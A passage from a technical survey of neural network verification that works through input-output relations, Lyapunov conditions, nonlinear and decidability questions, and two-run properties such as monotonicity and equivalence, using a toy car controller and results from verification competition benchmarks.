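These numbers are optimistic for intervals because they are based on 16 pieces per input, which would not be enough for a larger version of the car network. Every extra input with a nonzero weight in the relation would add to the interval error, so each input would need more pieces.

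Splitting on neurons avoids this problem because the number of cases depends on the number of unstable neurons, not the number of inputs. It therefore suits networks with many inputs, but only if the domain tracks how the output depends on those inputs.

### LinearizeNN

The toy network shows that region-based methods can prove linear relations between inputs and outputs, but not that they can do so for networks of realistic size. The best evidence on whether they can is the LinearizeNN benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues included in the 2025 competition.

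The benchmark's network, which steers a taxiing aircraft, has four inputs. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two represent changes in the surroundings and range from −0.8 to 0.8. The first part of the network generates a camera image from these inputs, and the second part uses that image to steer. The network has about 203,000 parameters.

The property compares this network with a set of simple linear models, each valid in its own region. Anyone who wants to analyse the aircraft's motion could then use the linear models in place of the network, provided that the approximation error has a known limit. For each region, the property is

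Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

Here Ax + b is the linear model's output, and L and U are the limits on the error. The input x appears on both sides of f(x), as in the car's property.

To get around what they called "the VNN-LIB limitation", the benchmark's developers added a skip connection and then a linear layer that computes the equation for each local model. In effect, a verifier has to show that f(x) − Ax − b stays between L and U.

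The benchmark has 60 instances. In the competition's main scoring, the results were:

| Tool | Main technique | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | Star sets | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with abstraction | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| NNV | Star sets | 40 | 1 | 41 |
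| SobolBox | Sampling | none (59 reported) | 1 | 60 by the competition's count |

SobolBox matched the best scores, but its 59 "unsatisfiable" verdicts are not proofs because it only samples the network. The counterexample it found is as valid as one from any other tool.

Four tools that mainly propagate regions through the network therefore proved every true property in the benchmark. These properties had inputs and outputs in the same inequality, and star sets, zonotopes and linear bounds were all precise enough to prove them. This contradicts the 2022 claim if it is read as a claim about methods, since the tools had needed a different way to state the property.

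The benchmark doesn't show which approach is better for such properties. Five tools with sound methods got full marks, so it can't rank them. Marabou, the tool that Daggitt and colleagues preferred, did not compete that year. The benchmark also has only four inputs, which makes splitting them practical. No entrant relied on plain intervals, the method for which the 2022 claim comes closest to being true. Intervals can prove a relation that holds with some margin, but only by splitting the input region into very small boxes.

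### Using the relation without an added output

The zonotope calculation for the car didn't need the added output. The analysis of the original network had already given f = s + 2.4375(ε₃ − ε₄), with s written in the same noise terms as x and y. A verifier that still has these expressions at the end can add 2x − y to f directly and get the same bounds. Star sets also allow this, and so do linear bounds, because they end as functions of the inputs. This explains how PyRAT could support input-output relations in the new query format by extending its "relational" zonotopes.

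In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) use the shared noise terms to translate a constraint on the output into a constraint on the inputs. They describe a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube whose coordinates are the noise terms. Each layer changes only the shadow, so the input and output regions are shadows of the same cube.

In their example, noise terms β₁ and β₂ describe the two inputs, and the network's first output is

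1 + 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂.

Suppose that outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. Then an unsafe input must satisfy β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. Since β₁ and β₂ both lie between −1 and 1, any unsafe inputs are in one corner of the input square, which covers an eighth of its area. The verifier has already proved that the other seven eighths are safe.

When the output also contains error terms, the method assumes that each takes its worst value, so that it never discards an unsafe input. The verifier then propagates the smaller input region through the network again. The ReLU errors are usually smaller the second time, so it may be able to discard more inputs. If no inputs remain, it has proved the property.

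We can try this on the property f ≤ 10, which the zonotope could not prove earlier because one pass gave an upper bound of 14.625. The error terms contribute at most 4.875, so any counterexample must have s > 10 − 4.875 = 5.125. For those inputs, s is positive and both neurons have known signs, so the network's output is exactly s, which is at most 9.75. This proves the property without a split.

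The same step doesn't help with the car's main property, where r = 2.4375(ε₃ − ε₄) contains none of the inputs' noise terms. Requiring r ≥ 1.25 constrains only the error terms, so the verifier can't rule out any sensor readings and has to split first. The better a controller follows the required relation, the less r depends on the inputs, so this refinement may be least useful for the properties that a good controller satisfies by the widest margin.

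Koller and colleagues' complete procedure alternates between splitting and refining, starting with a split. They state the method only for constraints on outputs, but adding an output extends it to linear relations between inputs and outputs. CORA, which solved all of LinearizeNN, uses this refinement.

### Combining "and" and "or" in one output

Added outputs can also encode the logical structure of a property. Elboher and colleagues' construction, described in the section on SMT solving, replaces "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃" with the condition that a sum of two ReLUs is positive. In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) rely on this kind of reduction when they assume that every network has one output y and every query has the form y > c, which they say involves no loss of generality.

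The DNNV framework (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) automated a similar reduction. It translates properties and networks for 13 verifiers, some of which accept only one kind of property. MIPVerify, for example, accepts only robustness properties, so it could not accept the requirement that if a network labels a picture a coat, pullover must score at least as high as sneaker.

DNNV converts such a property in several steps:

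1. It negates the property and rewrites the result as a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a group of linear inequalities joined by "and".
2. It makes a separate problem out of each alternative.
3. For each inequality in the group, it adds a neuron that computes ReLU(left side − right side), with the inequality written in the form "left side ≤ right side". This is the amount by which the output breaks the inequality, or 0 if the output satisfies it.
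4. It adds up these neurons.

The sum is 0 exactly when the output satisfies every inequality in the group, and the input is then a counterexample. The original property therefore holds if the sum is always positive for every group. DNNV turns this into a robustness problem by adding a second output that is always 0. The property to prove is then that the first output is always larger than the second.

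Together with some simplifications of network structure, this raised the share of existing benchmarks that the verifiers could handle from 30% to 74%.

Shriver and colleagues state their theorem for inequalities over both input and output variables, which would include the car's property. But their algorithm sorts the constraints into input constraints and output constraints, and the added neurons receive only the network's outputs. An inequality that contains both kinds of variable fits neither group. The algorithm would also need a skip connection that passes the inputs to the added neurons.

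The reduction can make a property easier to prove. Recall the requirement that either car (score x) or truck (score −x) must score higher than clear road (score −0.5), for x between −1 and 1. Testing the two comparisons separately was inconclusive. With the reduction, the added output is

ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x),

and the verifier has to show that it is always positive. A ReLU is never smaller than its input, so the sum is at least (x + 0.5) + (0.5 − x) = 1. Linear bounds find this in one pass, and a zonotope gives a lower bound of 0.75, which is also enough. Intervals fail again, because they allow both ReLUs to be 0 at once.

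The reduction saves no work for robustness. The network must not give any wrong label a higher score than the right one, so the verifier has to show that a sum of ReLUs, one for each wrong label, is always 0. The sum is 0 only if every ReLU is 0, so this takes the same work as testing the labels one at a time.

Elboher and colleagues note that the number of added neurons is typically negligible relative to the size of the network. But each added neuron can be unstable, so it can loosen the bounds or need a split of its own. The simple output added for a linear relation causes neither problem.

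Strict inequalities also complicate the reduction. DNNV replaces "less than b" with "at most b′", where b′ is the largest floating-point number below b. Shriver and colleagues note that this works for floating-point numbers but not for real numbers, since there is no largest real number below b.

### The costs of changing the network

Adding an output makes the verified file different from the one that runs in the car or aircraft. Roy and colleagues raise this objection to the common practice of merging networks before verification, and it applies equally to a network with an added layer. The proof covers the deployed network only if the change was correct. Someone also has to repeat the change after each retraining, and each relation needs its own weights in the added layer.

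If an engineer gets the signs wrong, the added output might be f − 2x + y instead of f + 2x − y. For the correct controller, this equals 2y − 4x, which is far outside the limits, so the verifier reports a counterexample. The engineer can run that input through the original network, calculate f + 2x − y by hand, and discover the mistake. But for the backwards controller, f − 2x + y is always 0, so the verifier proves the property for a controller that steers the car off the road, with no counterexample to alert the engineer to the mistake.

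Running both files on some random inputs is a quick check: the added output should match the value calculated from the deployed network's output. At x = 2 and y = 1, the correct controller outputs −3, so the added output should be 0. With the wrong signs, it would be −6. This check catches most mistakes in the weights, but it does not prove that the two files agree on every input.

Software can also make the change automatically. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes how CAISAR searches a specification for arithmetic that VNN-LIB can't express and moves it into the network as extra operations. This avoids manual errors, and verifiers support these operations more widely than complex queries. However, the edited networks caused other problems.

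Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten ACAS Xu properties. They wrote each property in physical units and let CAISAR build the rescaling into the network, then compared the results with those for the original networks:

- **PyRAT** proved six of the ten properties on the original networks but only two on the edited ones. It timed out on the rest.
- **nnenum** solved all ten originally and seven after the change. It crashed on the other three because of a known bug in the code that reads network files.
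- **Marabou's Python version** reported counterexamples to three properties that are true.
- **Marabou itself** failed on all ten edited networks, because it does not support the operation that joins separate values into one list.

The last result makes it harder to use one specification with many tools. Marabou can handle an input-output relation directly, but it may be unable to read a network that someone has edited to help other verifiers handle the same relation.

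These figures come from changes to the inputs, not from input-output relations. Part of the slowdown is also specific to CAISAR, which splits the inputs into single numbers and adds separate operations for each, whereas verifiers work best on whole arrays. One linear layer with a skip connection should slow verification much less, and most tools had no trouble with the one in LinearizeNN. Alberti and colleagues say it is still an open question how much of a specification should go into the network.

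If a verifier accepts VNN-LIB 2.0, the user can write the relation in the query without changing the network, and can therefore submit the same file that the car or aircraft runs. The verifier may still add an output internally, but then its developers have to get the conversion right only once.

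## Relations that are not linear

The road property guarantees that the car never leaves the road, but an engineer may also want to prove that it returns to the centre line after a gust. The usual tool for this is a Lyapunov function, a function V of the system's state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If V falls at every step, the system keeps getting closer to the target. The requirement is

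V(next state) < V(state)

for every state in some region, apart from the target itself.

The current state is the network's input, and the next state depends on the network's output. The condition is therefore an input-output relation, like the car's road property, but it is rarely linear.

### A Lyapunov condition for the car

Suppose that there is no wind and the sensor is exact. If the car's current position is p and its previous one is q, its next position is 2p − q + f(p, q). Take

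V(p, q) = 2p² + q².

As before, write r for f(p, q) + 2p − q, which is now exactly the next position. The next state is (r, p), so V changes from 2p² + q² to 2r² + p². It falls if

2r² < p² + q².

The road property set a fixed limit of 1.25 on the size of r. Here the limit shrinks as the car approaches the centre line. The size of r must be below 2 at p = q = 2 and below 0.1 at p = q = 0.1.

The two-neuron controller satisfies the condition, because r is always 0 and V at least halves at every step. A controller that always outputs 0 violates it, because from p = 1 and q = 0 the car drifts to position 2 and V rises from 2 to 9.

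If the controller keeps a centred car at the centre, both sides of the condition are 0 at p = q = 0, so the strict inequality fails there. Engineers therefore leave out a small region around the target. For the car, we can check the ring of states where V is between 0.02 and 9, all of which are within 3 units of the centre line. If the condition holds throughout the ring, a car that starts there stays on the road and reaches V < 0.02, within about 0.15 of the centre line, after a finite number of steps. Its behaviour after that needs a separate argument.

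### Where linear methods stop

Multiplying out r² gives terms such as f² and 4pf. A linear constraint can multiply a variable only by a fixed number, so the formula that Reluplex solves cannot include them.

After the solver has split on the neurons and fixed the sign of each one, f is a linear function of p and q, but the condition is still quadratic. Each case therefore needs a method for quadratic inequalities instead of a linear program. Marabou accepts products of two variables, but it approximates them, so it is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer.

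VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the condition. With the same network declaration as for the road property, the query is:

```
(assert (>= (+ (* 2.0 X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 0.02))
(assert (<= (+ (* 2.0 X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 9.0))
(assert (>= (* 2.0 (+ Y[0] (* 2.0 X[0]) (- X[1]))
                   (+ Y[0] (* 2.0 X[0]) (- X[1])))
            (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1]))))
```

The first two lines describe the ring, and the rest specify a state at which V does not fall. The grammar that Roy and colleagues give for the format has no powers or division, so squares appear in the query as products, and users have to multiply out any fractions.

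Even this format cannot express many systems. For example, gravity's pull on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle, so a Lyapunov condition for a pendulum contains a sine however simple V is. Verifiers are also not required to support products, although α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both scored on the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark in 2026.

### Solving with a tolerance

dReal is an SMT solver for formulas that contain products, sines, exponentials and similar functions. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver gives one of two answers:

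- **Unsatisfiable:** the query has no solution, so the property holds.
- **δ-satisfiable:** the query has a solution if we loosen every constraint by δ.

Loosening a constraint by δ turns a ≥ b into a ≥ b − δ, and turns an equation a = b into the requirement that a and b differ by at most δ. This also loosens the equations that describe the network, so the solution may not match anything the network can compute.

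An answer of "unsatisfiable" proves the property, but "δ-satisfiable" leaves open whether it is true. For the two-neuron controller, the loosened Lyapunov condition is roughly p² + q² ≤ δ, and every state in the ring has p² + q² of at least 0.01. With δ = 0.001, the loosened query still has no solution, so the solver must return "unsatisfiable". With δ = 0.05, the state p = q = 0 satisfies every loosened constraint, so the solver may return "δ-satisfiable" even though the property is true. The user can run the reported state through the real network to check whether V falls there, and try a smaller δ if it does.

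The tolerance δ lets the solver, in theory, always reach an answer on a bounded region, because it never has to decide a question that depends on a difference much smaller than δ.

dReal searches by dividing the region into boxes. It uses interval arithmetic to discard parts of a box where some constraint cannot hold, then splits what is left. Like interval analysis, it therefore loses track of how quantities depend on one another.

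We can estimate how small the boxes must be for plain interval analysis to work on the car. In a box of width w, the calculated range of r is −3w to 3w, as in the previous section, so 2r² is at most 18w². If the nearest point of the box is at distance d from p = q = 0, then p² + q² is at least d². The box is therefore safe if 18w² < d², that is, if w is below about 0.24d.

At a distance of 0.1, the boxes must be narrower than 0.024. Covering the whole ring with boxes of that size takes about 36,000 boxes. A solver that uses wider boxes farther out needs only around a thousand. dReal's pruning may reduce this number, but each extra state variable multiplies it.

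### Building the formula into the network

Another option is to extend the added output from the linear case. The network now computes

D = 2r² − p² − q²,

and the verifier has to show that D is negative throughout the ring. For a linear relation, the added output introduced nothing that needed a relaxation. D contains three squares, and each one needs its own bounds.

If t lies between l and u, the straight line between the two ends of the curve is an upper bound on t²:

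t² ≤ (l + u)t − lu.

Any tangent to the curve is a lower bound. The upper line is furthest from the curve in the middle of the range, where the gap is (u − l)²/4. For t between −2 and 2, the upper bound is 4 everywhere, although t² is 0 at t = 0. If the verifier splits the range at 0, the upper bounds become −2t and 2t, and the largest gap falls from 4 to 1. In general, halving a range cuts the largest gap to a quarter.

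Verifiers bound sines, sigmoids and products above and below with linear functions, then propagate these bounds through the rest of the calculation as they do for a ReLU. α,β-CROWN does this for any network made of operations it supports, including trigonometric functions. Kaulen and colleagues credit its branch and bound for such functions to GenBaB, which extends branch and bound from ReLU to general nonlinear functions.

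As with the sigmoid, splitting the inputs tightens the bounds on a square but never makes them exact. A verifier that keeps splitting can therefore prove any property that holds with some margin, given enough time and exact arithmetic. If the property holds with no margin, the verifier may keep splitting forever. Ending each Lyapunov ring a little short of the target keeps the margin above zero.

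Unlike dReal, these verifiers track how D depends on the inputs. After one split on a neuron, linear bounds show that r is exactly 0 for the two-neuron controller, leaving only p² and q² to bound. Clip-and-Verify, a method added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN developers report that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half when they verified neural network Lyapunov functions.

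### The power-grid benchmark

The best competition evidence for this approach comes from ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark. A network receives the electrical demand on a grid and predicts how to run it: how much each generator should produce and what the voltages should be. The prediction should satisfy four kinds of physical constraint:

- The power entering each point of the grid equals the power leaving it.
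- No line carries more than its limit.
- Each generator stays within its range.
- Each voltage stays within its range.

The first of these relates inputs to outputs, because the demand is an input. The power through a line also depends on the product of the voltages at its two ends and on the sine and cosine of an angle. Since VNN-LIB cannot express these functions, a second part of the network calculates how badly the prediction violates each constraint. The property then requires the worst violation to stay within a tolerance when the demand varies around a given starting point.

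The networks have between 22 and 402 inputs and up to 680,000 parameters. The 2025 results were:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved, out of 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 63 (91.3%) |
| SobolBox | none (54 reported) | 3 | 57 by the competition's count |
| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 39 (56.5%) |
| NNV | 17 | 0 | 17 (24.6%) |

SobolBox came second on points, but its 54 "unsatisfiable" verdicts are based on sampling, so they are not proofs. Among the sound methods, α,β-CROWN is well ahead of PyRAT, and both proved dozens of properties that involve sines, cosines and squares. A verifier could not have done this by halving every input range, because there were up to 402 inputs.

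The benchmark's developers chose the size of the variation and the tolerance by checking whether a simple gradient search could easily find a violation. This favours properties that hold with some margin, and such properties suit bound propagation. The developers also acknowledge that the variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

Curved functions are harder for these tools to handle when they occur throughout the network. Vision transformers, a type of image classifier, multiply computed values together in every layer. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of two small vision transformers, with two and three layers, and 200 ordinary robustness properties, excluding any that a basic bound calculation could already prove. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67.

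### Reducing polynomials to linear queries

If the condition contains only products and powers, we can replace it with linear constraints that an ordinary verifier accepts. Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer reduced polynomial constraints to linear queries in 2024. The car example shows how such a reduction can work.

A counterexample to the Lyapunov condition satisfies 2r² ≥ p² + q². It must then also satisfy two weaker constraints:

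|r| ≥ 0.7|p| and |r| ≥ 0.7|q|.

The ring needs the same treatment. If V is at least 0.02, then |p| or |q| is at least 0.08. If V is at most 9, then |p| is at most 2.13 and |q| is at most 3. These bounds on p and q are linear apart from the absolute values, which Marabou handles exactly.

Every counterexample to the original condition satisfies the new query, so if the verifier shows that the new query is unsatisfiable, it has proved the original property. This works for the two-neuron controller because r = 0 forces p and q to be 0, which the ring excludes.

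If the verifier finds a solution, we put it into the original inequality. Suppose that another controller gives r = 0.9 at p = q = 1. This satisfies the linear query, since 0.9 is more than 0.7. But 2r² is 1.62 and p² + q² is 2, so V falls and the counterexample is false. We can rule it out with another constraint that every real counterexample satisfies:

|r| ≥ 0.5(|p| + |q|).

At p = q = 1, this requires r to be at least 1 in size. Adding more constraints of this kind brings the linear query as close to the original as we like.

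A query that only just has no solution could need endless refinement, but polynomial queries can also be decided exactly. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. ReLU can be written in those terms, so an algorithm can decide any polynomial property of a ReLU network. Exact methods for polynomials slow down quickly as the number of variables grows, so it makes sense to use them only for cases that linear queries cannot settle.

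The reduction doesn't apply directly to sines and exponentials, so a user would first have to enclose them between polynomials. For example, sin t lies between t − t³/6 and t when t is positive. The exact method then decides a question about the enclosure rather than the sine.

### Keeping everything piecewise linear

An engineer who can choose V may be able to avoid curves altogether. Take V = 2|p| + |q| for the car. The next value is 2|r| + |p|, so V falls if

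2|r| < |p| + |q|.

An absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so we can build this condition into the network and keep the network piecewise linear. Any complete verifier for ReLU networks will then settle it, given enough time. The condition also implies the quadratic one, since it is the opposite of the last constraint in the linear query above.

V can also be a neural network, trained together with the controller. The verifier then has to analyse V twice, once for the current state and once for the next. If V and the controller both use ReLU, they are piecewise linear, so only the system's equations of motion can introduce terms that are not.

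LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, removes those too. It concerns a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. A small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the real equations. The complete network has six inputs and 275 parameters. Each instance covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V < c₂.

A complete verifier can then decide the query, but the proof covers only a drone that moves as the imitation predicts. To apply the proof to the real equations, someone also has to bound how much the imitation differs from them and show that V falls by more than that difference could add.

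α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances in 2025, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool appears in the results, so they don't show whether another approach would have done as well, or how α,β-CROWN would cope with the trigonometric functions in the original equations.

The cersyve benchmark allows a better comparison. It tests safety certificates, which are related to Lyapunov functions but require less. A safety certificate marks out a set of states that must contain no dangerous states and that the system must never leave. For the car, the set could be all states with V ≤ 9. V would not have to fall at every step, as long as it never rose above 9.

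The full collection covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, its developers merged the certificate, the controller, the equations of motion and the safety limits into a single network. The output specification is always two inequalities, one for each condition, and they must hold throughout a bounded state space. The competition used 12 instances:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
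|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 11, with a penalty on the other |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The six counterexamples were easy to find, and even SobolBox, which only samples, found them all. The tools differed mainly in how many of the true certificates they could prove, even though the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. CORA proved as many as α,β-CROWN, but a single penalty, for a wrong verdict or a missing counterexample, reduced its score to zero.

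Kaulen and colleagues list only linear layers, skip connections and ReLU for the LSNC-ReLU and cersyve networks, so ml4acopf is the only one of the three benchmarks about physical systems that tests verifiers on curved functions. The results for the other two are evidence that verifiers can handle the logical form of these conditions when every function is piecewise linear.

### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's question

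So far, the curves have come from the property or the physics. They can also come from the network's own activation functions. The sigmoid, for instance, is

σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1).

Nobody knows whether a complete verifier for such networks can exist, even for linear properties, whereas complete verifiers do exist for ReLU networks.

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Tarski proved that real arithmetic with addition, multiplication and comparison is decidable, and in the 1950s he asked whether it stays decidable if we add the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this question to networks that can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function called NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Verification of these networks is decidable if and only if the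 answer to Tarski's question is yes.

One half of the proof is short. We can replace each sigmoid y = σ(x) with the equation

(eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ,

which contains only arithmetic and exponentials. Tanh and NLReLU have similar equations. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore also decide every verification query.

The other half turns questions about exponentials into verification queries. Linear layers multiply only by fixed weights, so the query needs another way to multiply two variables. Logarithms provide one, because ln a + ln b = ln(ab). The logarithm itself comes from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

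σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x,

where σ⁻¹(x) is the number whose sigmoid is x, and tanh⁻¹(x) is the number whose tanh is x. At x = 0.5, the left side is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln 0.5.

A network of this kind doesn't compute σ⁻¹ directly, but we can write a query for an input a with σ(a) = x. This constraint is a linear input-output relation because it sets the output of one neuron equal to another input. The third term on the left is the NLReLU of x.

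The proof needs NLReLU only in this second half. For networks with just sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but Isac and colleagues do not prove the converse, so verification could be decidable for those networks even if the answer is no. They also cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

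Tarski's question was still open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) presented a positive answer as a conjecture. Most of the progress depends on Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Under the same assumption, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a simple set of axioms.

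Adding the sine makes the problem harder. Isac and colleagues note that arithmetic with exponentials, sines and the constants π and ln 2 is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every question about it. The sine is zero at infinitely many evenly spaced points, so formulas can use them to describe the whole numbers. A controller's angles normally stay within a bounded range, where the sine has only a few zeros, so this result doesn't directly rule out a complete method for Lyapunov conditions.

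These results all concern exact answers, and allowing some error removes the obstacle. For any activation function with a bounded slope, including sigmoid and tanh, finding the range of an output to within a chosen error is NP-complete, as is exact verification of ReLU networks.

Isac and colleagues also show that properties with "and", "or" and strict inequalities reduce to this problem. They handle "and" with a sum of ReLUs, as DNNV does. To require y < 0, they give the network an extra input ε, greater than 0 and at most 1, and require −ε − y ≥ 0. This expresses a strict inequality over the real numbers, which DNNV's method cannot do. They say similar constructions work for properties that contain activation functions.

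The tolerance here applies only to the final output, whereas dReal loosens every equation in the network. A small error in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones, so the same tolerance value can allow very different output errors in the two methods. Isac and colleagues leave open exactly how the two kinds of tolerance are related.

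## Properties of two inputs or two networks

The car's controller should steer back harder the further the car has drifted, so a larger reading x should give a smaller output. Checking this requires comparing the network's outputs for two readings, so a limit on a single run is not enough. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, call a property that compares several runs a hyperproperty. Cordeiro and colleagues use the word differently, for properties that must hold far from the data.

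### Four properties that compare runs

In the table, d is the largest allowed difference between two inputs, t is a tolerance on the output, and f′ is a compressed copy of the network f.

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | For all x, x′ and y: if x ≤ x′, then f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y). |
| Global robustness | For all x and x′: if x and x′ differ by at most d, they get the same label. |
| Fairness | For all (s, n) and (s′, n′): if s ≠ s′ and n and n′ differ by at most d, they get the same label. |
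| Equivalence | For all x in a region: −t < f′(x) − f(x) < t. |

In the fairness formula, s is a sensitive attribute such as gender, and n is all the other inputs describing a person. If s has only two values, we can fix it at 0 in one run and 1 in the other. The property does not cover inputs correlated with s, such as a postcode, unless the user lets those vary too.

Engineers compress networks to run them on small devices, for example by storing each weight in fewer bits. Equivalence limits how much compression can change the outputs. A stricter version, top-1 equivalence, requires both networks to give the same label. If the version in the table holds, so that every score changes by less than t, the label stays the same wherever the original network's highest score leads the others by at least 2t.

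No useful classifier with continuous inputs can satisfy global robustness as written in the table. An input labelled "dog" can be changed into one labelled "cat" in steps smaller than d. The label has to change at some step, and the inputs on either side of that step are a counterexample.

Two groups independently fixed this in 2024 by considering only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence as the winning score's lead over the runner-up. Suppose a network's score for "left" minus its score for "right" is 2x. If x can change by up to 0.1, the lead can change by up to 0.2, so the label cannot change when the lead is more than 0.2. Inputs near the boundary are excluded because their lead is too small.

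Athavale and colleagues instead use the probability that the network's final softmax layer assigns to the winning label. Softmax contains exponentials, so they had to replace it with a conservative linear approximation. Sometimes it is enough to convert the probability threshold into a minimum lead in scores. If the winner's probability is above κ, the runner-up's is below 1 − κ, so the lead is more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), or about 2.2 for κ = 0.9. A proof for every input with at least this lead therefore covers every input with a confidence of at least 90%, and its query contains no exponentials.

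### Two copies side by side

The standard construction, self-composition, treats two copies of the network as one network with twice as many inputs, neurons and outputs, and no connections between the halves. The comparison then becomes an ordinary query in which some constraints link the two sets of inputs and others link the two sets of outputs. For equivalence, the two halves have different weights and receive the same input.

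An SMT solver can take this query directly. For the car's monotonicity, let o be the output for readings x and y, and o′ the output for x′ and y. A counterexample has x ≤ x′ and o′ > o. As in earlier queries with strict inequalities, we require a small margin, o′ ≥ o + 0.001, because x = x′ would trivially satisfy o′ ≥ o.

The first neuron receives y − 2x in one copy and y − 2x′ in the other. Each can have either sign, which makes four combinations. Since x ≤ x′, the second value is never larger than the first, so the solver can discard the combination where only the second is positive. In the other three, the outputs are y − 2x and y − 2x′, and so

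o′ − o = 2(x − x′) ≤ 0.

This contradicts the required margin, so the query is unsatisfiable.

Using two copies of a network doubles the number of neurons to split. For an ACAS Xu network, this raises the maximum number of combinations of cases from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. The problem stays in the same complexity class, because two copies still form a single ReLU network with linear constraints, but the doubling can make a query infeasible in practice.

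### Why separate ranges fail

Region-based analysis has a different difficulty, which a single neuron illustrates. Let z lie between −1 and 1, and let z′ be within 0.1 of z. ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so ReLU(z′) and ReLU(z) differ by at most 0.1.

Analyzing the two runs separately gives a range of 0 to 1 for ReLU(z) and 0 to 1.1 for ReLU(z′). The analysis must then allow for any pair of values from these ranges, so its bounds on the difference are about ten times too wide. A zonotope gives tighter bounds because it records that z and z′ are close, but each ReLU adds its own error term, and the zonotope doesn't record that the two errors are nearly equal.

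| Method | Bounds on ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z) |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges | −1 to 1.1 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ rule) | −0.55 to 0.6 |
| Tracking the difference | −0.1 to 0.1 (exact) |

The same thing happens with the car. The zonotope analysis gave the output as y − 2x plus two error terms of up to 2.4375 each. With two copies there are four error terms, and

f(x, y) − f(x′, y) ≥ 2(x′ − x) − 9.75.

The true lower bound is 0, and the bound from one pass is far too loose to prove the property. Splitting the inputs never brings the bound all the way to 0, because the property holds with no margin when x = x′. Splitting on neurons does, but there are now twice as many neurons to split.

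Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, showed how serious this is with a simple test. They merged a network with an exact copy of itself, gave both the same input, and used two leading verifiers of the time to try to prove that the outputs were equal to within a small tolerance. DeepPoly could not prove it, and ReluVal, which refines symbolic intervals by splitting the inputs, timed out after several hours. A complete verifier would eventually finish, but only after a great deal of computation, even though the two networks are identical.

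### Tracking the difference

ReluDiff, a verifier by Paulsen and colleagues, avoids the problem by pairing each neuron with its counterpart in the other network. It analyzes both networks together and keeps an interval for the difference between the paired neurons' values, as well as the usual bounds on each value.

For a weighted sum, each incoming connection contributes two terms to the difference:

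new weight × difference so far + change in weight × old value.

The first term carries forward the differences from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that the changed weight introduces. If the two networks and their inputs are identical, both terms are 0 at every layer. ReluDiff therefore succeeds on the self-comparison test in a single pass, which takes less than a second.

For ReLU, the rule depends on what the verifier knows about each neuron's sign:

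- If both neurons are always positive, the difference stays the same.
- If both are always negative, the difference becomes 0.
- If both can have either sign, the difference can shrink towards 0 but cannot grow or change sign.

Further rules cover mixed cases, such as one neuron that is always positive and one that can have either sign. The original algorithm used a looser upper bound than the last rule in the list gives, and would produce −0.1 to 1.1 on the single-neuron example above. Paulsen and colleagues mention the tighter bound in a footnote, explaining that they had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper.

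In their running example, a neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, and compression rounds the weights to 2 and −2. With x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, the sum changes by 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is between 0.5 and 1.1. The neuron can have either sign, so after ReLU the difference is between 0 and 1.1. At the output of the whole network, the three approaches give:

| Method | Bounds on the change in output |
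|---|---|
| ReluVal, each network separately | −25.76 to 22.93 |
| ReluVal, merged network | −21.36 to 19.13 |
| ReluDiff | −0.53 to 6.81 |

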